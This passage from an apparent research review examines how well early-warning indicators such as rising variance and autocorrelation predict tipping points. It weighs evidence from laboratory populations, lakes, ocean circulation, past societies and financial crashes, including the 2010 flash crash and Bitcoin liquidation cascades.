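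The direction of the signal can vary in human groups, too. On Reddit's shared canvas in 2022, 10.4 million users placed coloured pixels, and groups often took over one another's pictures. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, found that either slower or faster recovery could precede a takeover. Their trained system detected half of the takeovers due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, and outperformed the standard indicators. It learned from data on thousands of pictures, and few institutions could supply that many examples.

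### Slower recovery before a smooth change

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, used one model of grazed land to produce both abrupt and smooth declines:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV² / (V² + 1)

Here V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure and K is the most vegetation the land can support. With K = 10, this is the same model as the harvested population described earlier, which collapses at c ≈ 2.60. With K = 5.2 the decline is sharp but continuous, and with K = 2 it is smooth and reversible. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one.

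With K = 2 and no grazing, the recovery rate is 1. As grazing increases to c = 1, the vegetation halves and the recovery rate falls to 0.5. Recovery then speeds up again, and the rate is back to 0.7 at c ≈ 1.9. During the slowdown, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61, and variance doubles if the shocks stay the same. A system that had used up three quarters of its remaining distance to a tipping point would show the same values, but this system has no tipping point.

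Kéfi and colleagues found the same rise before two other gradual changes, a population dwindling steadily to zero and a stable population beginning to oscillate. In these cases the recovery rate does reach zero. They suggest also looking at the measured quantity itself, since a population visibly heading for zero differs from one that has hardly changed. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals without an abrupt transition.

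Kéfi and colleagues take slowing to mean that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. That is worth knowing even where nobody expects a sudden shift, but it doesn't justify warning of a tipping point.

### Changes in the shocks or the measurements

Indicators can also rise while the recovery rate stays constant. Suppose the recovery rate λ is always 1 and measurements are one unit of time apart, so the autocorrelation is 0.37. Stronger shocks would raise the variance but not the autocorrelation, so a rise in variance without a rise in autocorrelation is a sign of stronger shocks.

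More persistent shocks are harder to recognise. The earlier formulas assumed that each shock is unrelated to the last, but a drought or a budget crisis continues from one measurement to the next. If the memory of the shocks fades at a rate κ, the autocorrelation becomes

ρ = (κe^(−λ) − λe^(−κ)) / (κ − λ)

If κ falls from 5 to 2 while the shocks keep their size, the autocorrelation rises from 0.46 to 0.60 and the variance doubles. The usual safeguard of requiring both indicators to rise therefore doesn't prevent a false alarm. A deliberate push would expose the error, because the displacement would still decay at the rate λ. If a push is impossible, a separate record of the shocks, such as rainfall, would help. Heßler and Kamps (2022) consider strong, correlated noise a severe problem for the statistical indicators, so in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated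 noise* they estimate the pull back towards the stable state directly.

A change of instrument can also make the variance fall while the autocorrelation rises. If an instrument's random errors have the same variance as the real fluctuations, they double the measured variance and halve the measured autocorrelation, from 0.37 to about 0.18. Switching to a perfect instrument reverses both changes. When the two measures move in opposite directions, it is worth checking whether the measuring method has changed. Opposite movement doesn't prove that the system is safe, since Schreiber's prey population showed the same combination before it died out.

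Researchers sometimes convert variance and autocorrelation into two estimates of the recovery rate and treat agreement between them as support for the method. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that the algebra largely guarantees this agreement in a record without gaps, even if the record is a series of random numbers. Removing 1 percent of the measurements noticeably weakened the agreement, so disagreement may reflect missing data rather than a flaw in the theory. Outliers lowered the autocorrelation and made systems look more stable than they were.

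### The prosecutor's fallacy

Indicators can look more reliable than they are when researchers test them on historical records known to end in a collapse, as many tests do. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this problem to a criminal case that reached California's supreme court in 1968. A mathematics instructor had put the probability that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the supreme court reversed the conviction. Among millions of people, several might match, so there can be a substantial chance that a person who matches is innocent, even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to match.

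Collapses by chance are rare in any one system, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will find some that happened by chance. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but the population still collapsed in 266 runs. They took 500 measurements from before each collapse and computed Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation. Many of these records showed much stronger upward trends in the two measures than records from runs not selected for collapsing.

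The collapses themselves produced the trends. A stable population keeps being pulled back toward its average, so it reaches the threshold only through a quick run of bad luck. If that run fills enough of the last window, autocorrelation rises because successive values resemble one another, and variance rises because they lie far from the average. Yet someone watching at the time would have had no good reason to predict a collapse, because the population was still more likely to recover.

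Cutting off the end of each record isn't practical, because nobody knows exactly where the run of bad luck began. In a system that really was approaching a tipping point, the cut would also remove part of the signal. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to each record. This gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they warn that this method may not be immune either. They recommend running experiments on several copies of a system and counting every outcome. For historical data, the nearest substitute is to run the same analysis on comparable systems that did not collapse.

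The indicators' successes in old records therefore overstate how well they would work in a live system. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that a manager has to anticipate problems in a species whose fate is still unknown.

The table compares the cases, assuming frequent measurements and, unless a row states otherwise, shocks of constant strength.

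| Case | Recovery from a small push | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Abrupt shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow approach to a tipping point | Slows | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| One large shock | Unchanged | Flat beforehand | Flat beforehand | Yes |
| Speed of change creeps up to the critical speed | Slows | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Speed of change jumps past the critical speed | Too little time to measure | No usable trend | No usable trend | Yes |
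| Boundary moves past a recovering system | Slows slightly or not at all | Little change | Little change | Yes |
| Tipping point in a part nobody measures | Slows only in that part | Flat | Flat | Yes |
| Chaotic food chain (Hastings and Wysham) | Not defined | Flat | Not reported | Yes |
| Chaotic prey population (Schreiber) | Not defined | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| Chance collapse picked out afterwards | Unchanged | Often rises | Often rises | Yes, by chance |
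| Smooth, reversible change | Slows, then speeds up | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | No |
| Stronger shocks | Unchanged | Rises | Flat | No, unless a shock crosses the boundary |
| More persistent shocks of the same size | Unchanged | Rises | Rises | No, unless a run of shocks crosses the boundary |
| More accurate instrument | Unchanged | Falls | Rises | No |

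## The record in ecology, climate and past societies

Only data from real systems can show how often they slow down before they shift, and how often the indicators rise and nothing follows. Researchers have studied laboratory cultures, whole lakes, decades of monitoring data, sea temperatures and the remains of ancient villages. The clearest successes come from experiments where researchers applied the pressure themselves. In routine monitoring data from lakes, the usual indicators have done little better than guessing.

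### Laboratory populations

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept many separate populations of water fleas, which are tiny freshwater crustaceans. They held some under constant conditions and gradually cut the food supply of others until those populations could no longer sustain themselves. Four indicators showed the approaching threshold as early as 110 days beforehand, or about eight generations, and the populations under constant conditions showed no such pattern. The comparison was important because swings left over from the start of the experiment obscured the signal when Drake and Griffen analysed the deteriorating populations alone.

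However, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that the water fleas seem to have crossed a gentler kind of threshold, at which numbers dwindle to zero without a sudden drop. They used yeast to produce a true tipping point. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their bodies, so each cell lives partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture to fresh food and discarded the rest. This acted as a death rate, which they could raise by moving a smaller fraction.

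Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities so that they could measure both the stable state and the edge of its basin. When they transferred between 1/500 and 1/1600 of the culture each day, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out. As the death rate rose, the stable state and the edge of its basin moved closer together, as in the model lake. Cultures with low death rates recovered from a one-day dose of salt, while those with high death rates went extinct, which confirmed that the basin had shrunk.

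Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 cultures at each death rate for five days. The standard deviation relative to the mean began to rise substantially when they moved about 1/1000 of the culture each day, well before the tipping point, and eventually more than quadrupled. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness showed no systematic change. These results are strong but depend on having dozens of copies of the same system. Five daily measurements of a single culture would have been far too few to estimate its autocorrelation.

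Early-warning signals can fail even in controlled laboratory conditions, as they did in the warming experiment described earlier (*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*). The number of individuals may not be the best quantity to monitor. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) slowly polluted cultures of *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimming organism. They expected behaviour to change first, then body form, then abundance. The populations responded in a predictable sequence that included a decline in swimming speed.

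### Adding predators to Peter Lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, applied the method to a whole lake. Peter Lake, in the northern United States, was full of small fish that ate zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in June and July 2009. They expected the bass to reduce the number of small fish, so that larger zooplankton could spread and eat more of the algae. They compared Peter Lake with a nearby lake that had the same weather but was already dominated by bass.

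Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. For about a month from early July 2009, and again in the first part of the 2010 season, the estimated recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero and autocorrelation was close to one. For most of 2009 and early 2010, variance was also higher than in the other lake. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar levels of zooplankton and chlorophyll. The signals therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

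The year's warning may have come too late to prevent the shift. Carpenter and colleagues write that the signals appeared while the transition was already under way. The bass had bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young ones, so removing the 42 added adults by then would probably not have restored the old food web. The experiment did not test whether a warning leaves time to reverse a shift, but researchers did act on an alarm in a later lake experiment.

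Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal, and they had designed the experiment to give the indicators the best possible chance of working. The pressure rose slowly compared with how fast the plankton responded, they measured far more often than most monitoring programmes do, and they had a second lake in which to check for false alarms.

### The mud of Lake Erhai

Sediments can extend the record to before monitoring began. In *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state* (2012), Wang and colleagues studied diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, preserved in mud from Lake Erhai in China. They concluded that the diatom community flickered for 10 to 30 years before it shifted around 2001, which would have been enough warning for almost any response.

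In *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013) objected that Wang and colleagues' flickering result may reflect how they processed their data more than the diatoms themselves. Wang and colleagues published a reply, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes still call the flickering a robust early warning in their 2026 review.

Sediment records also have unequal time steps, which Doncaster (2016) notes are a problem for most of the usual indicators. A slice of mud from deep in a core may cover four years, while a slice from near the top covers only one. If the years vary independently, averaging over four of them cuts the variance to a quarter, so variance would rise fourfold towards the present even in a lake that had not changed. Wang and colleagues may still be right, but their evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Peter Lake.

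### Routine monitoring data

Lake managers usually have monthly or fortnightly counts, collected for other reasons, rather than data from dozens of replicate lakes or sensor readings every five minutes. Three studies have tested the indicators on such counts, and the indicators performed poorly in all three.

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Burthe, Henrys and colleagues tested early-warning signals on 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, averaging 39 years in length. They looked for turning points, where a population's long-term trend changed between rising, falling and level. A warning counted as correct if a turning point followed within ten years. Of the 170 cases they could classify using variance, 9 percent were correct warnings, 53 percent were warnings without a turning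 point and 38 percent were turning points without a warning. With autocorrelation, the shares were 13, 47 and 40 percent of 152 cases.

By these figures, variance rose before only about one turning point in five, and about 85 percent of its alarms were false. Autocorrelation rose before about one in four, and 79 percent of its alarms were false. The timing of warnings and turning points was more consistent than chance would explain in only two of the 35 records with turning points.

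However, a turning point is a much weaker event than a tipping point. A population that stops growing and levels off has passed a turning point, but it may be stable. Burthe and colleagues reply that, in theory, the indicators should also rise before gradual transitions. That holds for transitions in which recovery slows, but nobody knows how many of these turning points involved such slowing.

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, avoided much of this problem by choosing five lakes whose sudden, lasting shifts ecologists thought they understood. For each lake they picked quantities that the known mechanism should affect, which gave them 16 records from before a shift. Autocorrelation rose in ten of the 16, standard deviation in nine, and both together in five. Skewness changed in the expected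 direction in seven, and a fourth indicator, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones, rose in ten.

At least one of the four indicators gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, often years ahead. Chance alone could produce a similar count, because four coin tosses include at least one head 15 times out of 16 on average. Ten or more heads in 16 tosses come up about 23 percent of the time. Gsell and colleagues also compared their trends with artificial records that had no approaching tipping point. Only three of the 64 trends stood out from chance at more than half of the window lengths they tried.

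One of the five lakes was Lake Veluwe, whose slow return to clear water is among the better examples of hysteresis. Gsell and colleagues examined its non-algal murkiness, which fell sharply in 1995. Beforehand, all four indicators had moved opposite to the direction expected ahead of a tipping point.

Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe work by Titus and Watson in which slow pressure narrows a basin of attraction without flattening it, so the system recovers faster and both indicators decline. But if either a rise or a fall can be a warning, an analyst has to know the mechanism beforehand, or any trend will seem to confirm the theory.

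Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators give false alarms in stable lakes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues included such cases in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023). Using plankton records from nine lakes, they first identified which changes looked like real tipping points. The total amount of plankton had to shift abruptly both over time and in response to a small change in conditions, cluster around two separate values and show some hysteresis. They tested plant and animal plankton separately, and only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type met these criteria. Lake Mendota's plankton did not, although earlier research had identified a regime shift there.

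This left 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that worked best on the lakes with tipping points, so their results are close to a best case. The most successful methods combined many species and analyzed a window of data that grew as new data arrived. They classified 59 percent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but the uncertainty range of both estimates included 50 percent, the score expected from a coin toss. The standard method, which slides a window of fixed length along the record of a single group of species, classified 29 percent of cases correctly with yearly data.

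O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated tipping points. In one version it detected 92 percent of the approaching tipping points in monthly data but also raised an alarm in 80 percent of the other records. Given the mix of records in this study, only about 17 percent of its alarms would be correct, barely above the 15 percent of all records (44 of 286) that were approaching a tipping point. When its training data were rescaled, it raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the approaching tipping points. Its developers advise tailoring it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do. This may partly explain why these results were worse than those in the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues.

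| Study | Indicator | Changes preceded by a signal | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burthe and colleagues | Variance | About 20% of turning points | About 85% of alarms |
| Burthe and colleagues | Lag-1 autocorrelation | About 24% of turning points | About 79% of alarms |
| Gsell and colleagues | Standard deviation | 9 of 16 records | No stable lakes to test |
| Gsell and colleagues | Lag-1 autocorrelation | 10 of 16 records | No stable lakes to test |
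| O'Brien and colleagues, monthly data | EWSNet, original scale | 92% | 80% of records without a tipping point |
| O'Brien and colleagues, monthly data | EWSNet, rescaled | 12% | 23% of records without a tipping point |
| O'Brien and colleagues, monthly data | Most autocorrelated combination of species | 62% | 51% of records without a tipping point |

The researchers offer several reasons for these failures. Phytoplankton reproduce within days, so a monthly average blends several generations. Gsell and colleagues found autocorrelation far below one in many records, and take this to mean that outside disturbances triggered the shifts well before the tipping point. Several processes in a lake can also damp one another's fluctuations. O'Brien and colleagues add that species differ in how strongly they show slowing, so a warning can depend on which species researchers count. They also argue that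 many of the abrupt changes were probably not tipping points.

By the time Gsell and colleagues published their results, Scheffer, who did much to popularise the method, had already concluded that it could not predict shifts. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that a shift can never be predicted because chance is always involved. He said researchers can measure whether a system is losing vitality, and he now preferred to speak of indicators of resilience. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it gives a manager less reason to act on any particular day.

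In their 2026 review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes similarly recommend treating the indicators as probabilistic evidence of changing resilience, and consider them not yet fully developed into a working forecasting tool. They expect the indicators to perform poorly on coral reefs, which mostly shift after heatwaves, storms or disease, and find that the evidence supports this. They note that researchers studying drylands have rarely tested a warning before the outcome was known.

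### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists cannot run repeated experiments on the whole Earth. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace much of the interest in early warnings to a 2008 study by Dakos and others, which found that autocorrelation rose before major climate shifts in the distant past. The most ambitious attempt to use the method for prediction concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth.

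Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation would collapse. Direct measurements go back only to 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute, after correcting for global warming. Variance and autocorrelation had both risen. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold, the kind of tipping point in the equation dx/dt = μ − x², and that the pressure on it was increasing at a steady rate. On those assumptions, they expected a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095.

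The simple equation shows how such a date is calculated and why small errors can change it greatly. Because λ = 2√μ, the square of the recovery rate λ falls linearly if the pressure rises steadily, and it reaches zero at the tipping point. Suppose λ was 1 a century ago and is 0.8 today. Its square has fallen from 1 to 0.64, which puts the tipping point about 180 years away. A 10 percent error in today's estimate would change that to about 110 years if λ is really 0.72, or about 340 years if it is really 0.88.

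Errors of that size are hard to avoid with nineteenth-century ship measurements. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) repeated the forecast with different data and methods and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065. Early observations of the ocean are sparse, and the methods used to fill the gaps can themselves change the variance and autocorrelation. Surface temperature is also only an indirect measure of the circulation, and past trends in pressure may not continue.

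That range makes the forecast date of very little use, even to someone who accepts that the circulation has a tipping point, but it does not show that the circulation is safe. A planner could still reasonably treat the loss of stability as a risk without relying on any date, though some of the apparent loss may come from changes in how people measured the ocean.

### Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies

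The closest precedent for detecting slowing in human institutions comes from archaeology. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) studied farming populations in nine regions of Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds, assuming that more people leave more remains. Populations grew quickly after farming arrived and later collapsed. In seven of the nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Simulations suggested that dating errors and uneven sampling were unlikely to explain the pattern.

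*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses a more precise record. Tree rings in building timbers show when people cut the wood, so the researchers could track construction year by year in what is now the southwestern United States. Pueblo societies went through several dramatic transformations, and signs of slowing recovery preceded them. Archaeologists have also found evidence of growing violence, and in some cases growing inequality, towards the end of the periods before these transformations. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that droughts did the most damage to societies that were already fragile.

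Both studies began with known collapses, which exposes them to the prosecutor's fallacy. Studying several Pueblo transformations does not remove the problem, because a run of bad luck could precede every collapse archaeologists select.

These records are also far from anything a government could use. Counts of radiocarbon dates reveal slowing only over centuries, which is longer than any council could have waited for a trend. The Pueblo record has a reading for every year, but it measures building, which may not show much about how well people could settle disputes or change course. Those abilities are closer to what matters for human control.

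### What the successful tests had in common

The successful experiments on water fleas, yeast and Peter Lake shared several advantages. The researchers caused the shift themselves, so they knew what was driving it. They took measurements frequently relative to how fast the system recovered, and they could compare the stressed system with one under less stress or none. They also increased the stress gradually or held it constant at each level.

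Monthly data can miss a slowdown in recovery that daily data would show. If disturbances in a lake's algae fade at a rate of 0.2 per day and the rate then halves, autocorrelation rises from 0.82 to 0.90 in daily measurements, but only from 0.002 to 0.05 in measurements taken every 30 days. Gsell and colleagues found that fortnightly records did no better than monthly ones, but both may be too sparse for organisms that live for days. For slower systems, van der Bolt and colleagues showed that the record must also be long enough to capture the system's response, even if measurements are frequent.

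Knowing the mechanism helps an analyst decide what to measure, but it did not make the indicators reliable in the five lakes that Gsell and colleagues chose because their mechanisms were known. A comparison system doesn't strengthen the signal, but without one an analyst can't tell a warning from the effects of bad weather or count false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that nutrients and other influences on real lakes often change in steps and pulses rather than building slowly. The successful experiments combined a known mechanism, a comparison system and slow pressure, so they cannot show which of these a monitoring programme could do without.

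## The record in financial markets

Markets are more like institutions run by people and AI than lakes are, so they are a better test of whether the indicators would work in such institutions. Much of the trading is automated, shocks spread within seconds, and traders and their algorithms can react to a published warning. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, describe market participants as "atoms that can think". Market data are also far better than most lake data, with daily prices going back more than a century and, for recent years, records of every transaction.

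### Major stock-market crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, analysed three American and two European stock indices before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They ended each record at the market's peak so that the fall could not create a signal. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none before any of the crashes, while variance generally rose, most clearly in the Dow Jones index. They concluded that random shocks had grown stronger while the market's tendency to return to balance had not weakened.

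They then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for equally strong rises in variance and found 16. Nine came before a crash or a lesser economic crisis, and the other seven were not followed by either. Counting nine as correct is generous, because one of those signals ended more than two years before the 1929 crash and another began more than four years before the 2000 crash. If a crisis had to follow within a year of a signal's start, seven of the 16 would count as correct.

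All of this was retrospective. The closest they came to a forecast was their analysis of September 2011 to September 2015, when variance rose strongly in the NASDAQ and the German index but not in the other three indices. They wrote that a continued rise over the next few months could indicate an impending crisis. No crash comparable to 2008 occurred in the next few years.

Diks and colleagues tested six daily series before four crises: Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. At first nearly every indicator showed a highly significant trend, but many of these trends were downward. After they corrected for overlapping windows, only one rise in autocorrelation remained significant, before Black Monday, with a 4.5 percent probability of arising by chance. Autocorrelation rose over the last 200 trading days before that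 crash but fell over the last 500.

Even that one result is weak. Diks and colleagues ran 36 tests, one for each combination of three indicators, six series and two record lengths, so chance alone would produce about two results below the 5 percent level. They got two, this one and another that they traced to a flaw in how they had estimated the indicator.

Stock prices may show little slowing, because a share price has no obvious level to return to after a shock, as a lake's turbidity does after a storm. If traders knew where the price would settle, they would buy or sell until it was already there. Economists therefore often model prices as a random walk, in which every shock is permanent and the recovery rate λ is zero even in quiet times. For a pure random walk, the autocorrelation left after detrending depends on how closely the analyst's curve follows the price, so it cannot be used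 to judge how near a crash is.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the same history, in which the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all had recognisable precursors, including accelerating growth, closer movement between assets and volatility that was often stable or falling. Guttal and colleagues, however, found rising variance before the same four crashes. Both could be right, because volatility measures how much daily returns vary, while their variance measures how far prices stray from a smooth trend. Someone watching the market in 2007 would still have needed to know which measure to trust.

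### Finer data and links between markets

Daily prices might be too sparse to show the slowing. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, tested this on the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen, for which they had every transaction. They counted a signal only if autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations rose together and ended high. With prices taken every 15 or 30 seconds, they found up to three days of signals before the Australian dollar's sharpest fall, on 6 October 2008. The signals became unreliable when prices were taken more than about two minutes apart, and most disappeared beyond ten minutes.

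Wen and colleagues found that an unusually large price move was 1.7 to 12 times as likely after a recent signal as without one, depending on the currency pair and the indicator. That is useful to a trader, but such moves are rare, and in most cases they could say only that the probability after a signal was above 10 percent. They also tuned their settings on the same data, so the signals would probably perform worse on new data. Sparse data cannot fully explain the failures in stock markets, since Guttal and colleagues report similar results with minute-by-minute prices.

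A single price may also fail to reveal a weakness in the connections between banks or markets. Diks and colleagues cite work by Quax and others on interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one party pays a fixed rate of interest and the other a variable one. Quax and others measured how far information in the price of one-year swaps carried over to swaps with longer terms. This distance grew before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. It crossed a warning level 118 trading days before the bankruptcy in the dollar market and 67 days before it in the euro market, though the first dollar warning lasted only eight days. Autocorrelation gave no clear warning in the same data. This study was also retrospective, and it covered only one bankruptcy.

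*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (Gatfaoui and de Peretti, 2019) examined links among ten European stock exchanges. It treated two exchanges as linked if unexpected price changes on one helped to predict those on the other a day later. Before some market shifts, clusters of linked exchanges repeatedly formed and dissolved. Gatfaoui and de Peretti call this flickering, although here the term describes links that come and go rather than changes in the state of the market.

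In data from 1998 to 2014, the indicator scored 0.89 about a year before a shift, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that period contained only three shifts, and only one of them, in July 2007, was the start of a crisis. A second test used data from 2014 to 2018, which had been kept separate. The indicator missed the first two turning points in France and Britain and the first three in Germany. It detected the last two in each country, which were the end of a fall in February 2016 and the start of a rise in June. This is one of the few tests on later data, and the indicator did not predict a crash in it.

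### Scoring the indicators on ordinary days

A fairer test scores an indicator on every trading day, including the thousands on which nothing happened. *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils* (Bertschinger and Pfante, 2020) did this for the American S&P 500 index from 1950 to 2016. It dated the start of each turbulent period with a fixed statistical rule, which gave about one every five years. Its slowing indicator fitted recent variance with both a constant and a curve that rises towards a tipping point, and measured how much better the curve fitted.

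On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, this indicator scored 0.67 one day ahead, 0.63 a week ahead and 0.53 four weeks ahead. A plain average of recent volatility did better, scoring 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67. The theory of tipping points therefore did not improve on the common observation that volatile days tend to follow volatile days. The slowing indicator had worked well on simulated markets built to have a tipping point, so its poor result here may mean the real market doesn't have one.

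*Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) gives a newer and more favourable result from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Researchers sorted the computer servers that place orders into groups that trade in similar ways, then looked for groups whose activity slowed. The paper reports warnings of large price movements within days, but says the method needs refinement before anyone can use it.

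### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of a largely automated market took place within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down about 4 percent, dropped a further 5 to 6 percent and then rebounded almost as fast. The two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that year. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace of selling by recent trading volume, regardless of price.

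High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, which created a self-reinforcing feedback loop. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. Because the market recovered by itself, this was not the kind of lasting shift that Abrams and colleagues call a tipping point.

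Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-frequency World* (2012) that an indicator of theirs had given warning. The indicator, known as VPIN, measures how one-sided trading is. If buyers or sellers know something that market makers do not, the firms that stand ready to trade with anyone will lose money and may withdraw. To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, estimates the volume B started by buyers and the volume S started by sellers in each, and averages the imbalance over the last n buckets:

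VPIN = (1/n) · Σ |B − S| / V

A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 bought and 300 sold contributes an imbalance of 0.4 to VPIN. Easley and colleagues report that VPIN was above 95 percent of its past values by 1:08 p.m. and reached a record just before the selling program began. The 1:08 reading is weak evidence, since VPIN is that high about 5 percent of the time. The record would be much stronger evidence.

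In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Andersen and Bondarenko rejected the claim. When they recalculated the measure, it reached its record high after the crash, not before. They also found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues disputed their calculations in a published reply.

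Market data do not always show who started a trade, so Easley and colleagues inferred it from price changes. If the price falls by two standard deviations within an interval, their rule counts about 98 percent of the volume as sales, whoever started the trades. Large price swings therefore raise VPIN even if trading is balanced. In another 2015 paper, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated VPIN from exchange records that identified buyers and sellers almost perfectly, and it moved in the opposite direction from VPIN based on price changes. Their finding seems to rule out VPIN as a measure of one-sided trading, and it leaves the flash crash without a convincing early warning.

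### Forced sales of Bitcoin

Automatic rules have also amplified more recent price falls on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders bet on the price of Bitcoin with borrowed money. When losses use up a trader's deposit, the exchange's software sells the position at any price, which pushes the price down and forces further sales. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions within hours.

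Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, examined seven of these cascades from 2022 to 2025 and repeated each analysis with 39 combinations of settings. Garcia Seuma first analysed the October 2025 cascade and found that autocorrelation had risen beforehand in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price, which suggested that analysts had been watching the wrong quantity. Garcia Seuma then tested this idea on a cascade from August 2024 and found a signal in the price but hardly any in borrowing or order flow.

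Autocorrelation in the price rose before five of the seven cascades under at least two thirds of the settings tested. It rose before the other two, which followed sudden tariff announcements, under a tenth of the settings or fewer. The five had developed over hours or days. This difference fits the theory, because when a surprise hits a market within minutes, there is no slow approach to detect. But Garcia Seuma formed this explanation after seeing the results and presents it as a hypothesis to test on future cascades.

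An earlier study, *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, treated rising variability as a warning of cryptocurrency collapses and acknowledged that it might produce errors that are hard to detect. Garcia Seuma found that the variance of the price rose before nearly every cascade but also in ordinary periods. The only pattern that held in all six cascades with suitable data was a fall in the variance of the ratio of buying to selling orders. In four of the six, this variance fell more steeply than it did before at least 95 percent of 300 ordinary moments. In the other two, the fall looked like ordinary trading, so Garcia Seuma does not recommend the pattern as an alarm for single events.

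### An indicator built on a known mechanism

Banking regulators have had more success with an indicator that does not use recovery times. The credit-to-GDP gap, developed at the Bank for International Settlements, is the difference between a country's private debt, as a share of annual output, and the slow-moving trend in that share. If debt is 162 percent of output and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 12 percentage points. A large gap can warn of a banking crisis because easy lending raises the price of houses and other collateral, which justifies more lending, until many borrowers cannot repay and banks fail together.

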